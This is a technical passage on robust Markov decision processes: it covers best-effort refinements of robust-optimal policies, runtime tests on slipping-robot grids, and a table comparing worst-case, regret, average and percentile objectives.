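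4. If necessary, make the same comparison starting from the most favourable model, and keep the actions whose value falls most slowly.

The algorithm was tested on grids where a robot may slip. Each move comes in two versions, one with a fixed slipping probability and one whose slipping probability is uncertain but never higher. Both versions have the same worst case, but only the uncertain one is best-effort, because it may slip less. The program PRISM, which returns an arbitrary robust-optimal policy, chose the best-effort version in 21% to 90% of states, depending mainly on which version came first in the input file. With step 2 added, it chose the best-effort version in every state. The running time rose from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds with 100 states and from 49 to 54 seconds with 10,000.

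In a second program, for state-rectangular sets, ordinary robust value iteration chose the best-effort version in none, about half or all of the states, again depending on the order. With either step 2 or step 3 alone, it chose that version in every state. With 900 states, step 2 increased the running time from about 163 to 274 seconds, while step 3 increased it only to 172.

These tests show that the method works and takes little compute, but not how often it matters. Abate and colleagues built a tie into every move, and they reported how many actions are best-effort but not how much return the planner gains. Exact ties are probably rarer when probabilities are estimated from data. They are most likely when the set is so large that nature can make every policy fail, as in the two-state example. Abate and colleagues propose extending the method to policies that are almost robust-optimal,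 which would make it more widely useful but weaken the guarantee slightly.

The algorithm requires independence between states, but the definitions and the first two steps don't. If a policy strictly dominates a robust-optimal one, it must be robust-optimal too, and its value under the most favourable model can't be lower. If either step leaves only one policy, that policy is therefore best-effort even for a coupled set. Grand-Clément proves a related result for any finite collection of models, which is usually a coupled set. He shows that at least one policy with the best worst case is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. For the other policies with the best worst case, he shows only that no policy does better under every model. Finding the robust-optimal policies is the hard part with coupled sets.

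### Other objectives

A planner can also replace the worst case with a different criterion. The table compares four criteria for choosing one of three policies, without mixing policies. The planner assigns a probability of 90% to model 1 and 10% to model 2.

| Policy | Return, model 1 | Return, model 2 | Worst case | Largest regret | Average | Return reached with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
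| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 6 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) develops the percentile objective, which maximizes the return that the policy reaches with a chosen probability. It favours policy A at 90% confidence and policy C at 95%. The Bayesian sets give a lower bound on this return. The objective automatically reflects links between states if the posterior contains them, but it does not measure how bad the remaining cases are, and finding the best policy is NP-hard.

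*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses several nested uncertainty sets with different confidence levels, so the planner doesn't have to choose a single level. The resulting problem reduces to a standard robust MDP.

Regret is the difference between a policy's return and the best return possible under the same model. Minimizing the largest regret favours policy B, which is never more than 4 below the best. Policy C has the best worst case but falls 5.5 short of the best if model 1 is true. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that most robust methods have concentrated on the worst case. Minimizing regret is a reasonable objective for a planner whose results others will judge with hindsight, but a policy with low regret can still have a return too low for the planner to survive.

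Maximizing the average over models favours policy A. If every model has positive weight, no other policy can strictly dominate one that maximizes the average. This approach requires no uncertainty set, but it does require a probability for each model. Policy A averages 9, but it doesn't suit a planner who can't accept a 10% chance of earning nothing.
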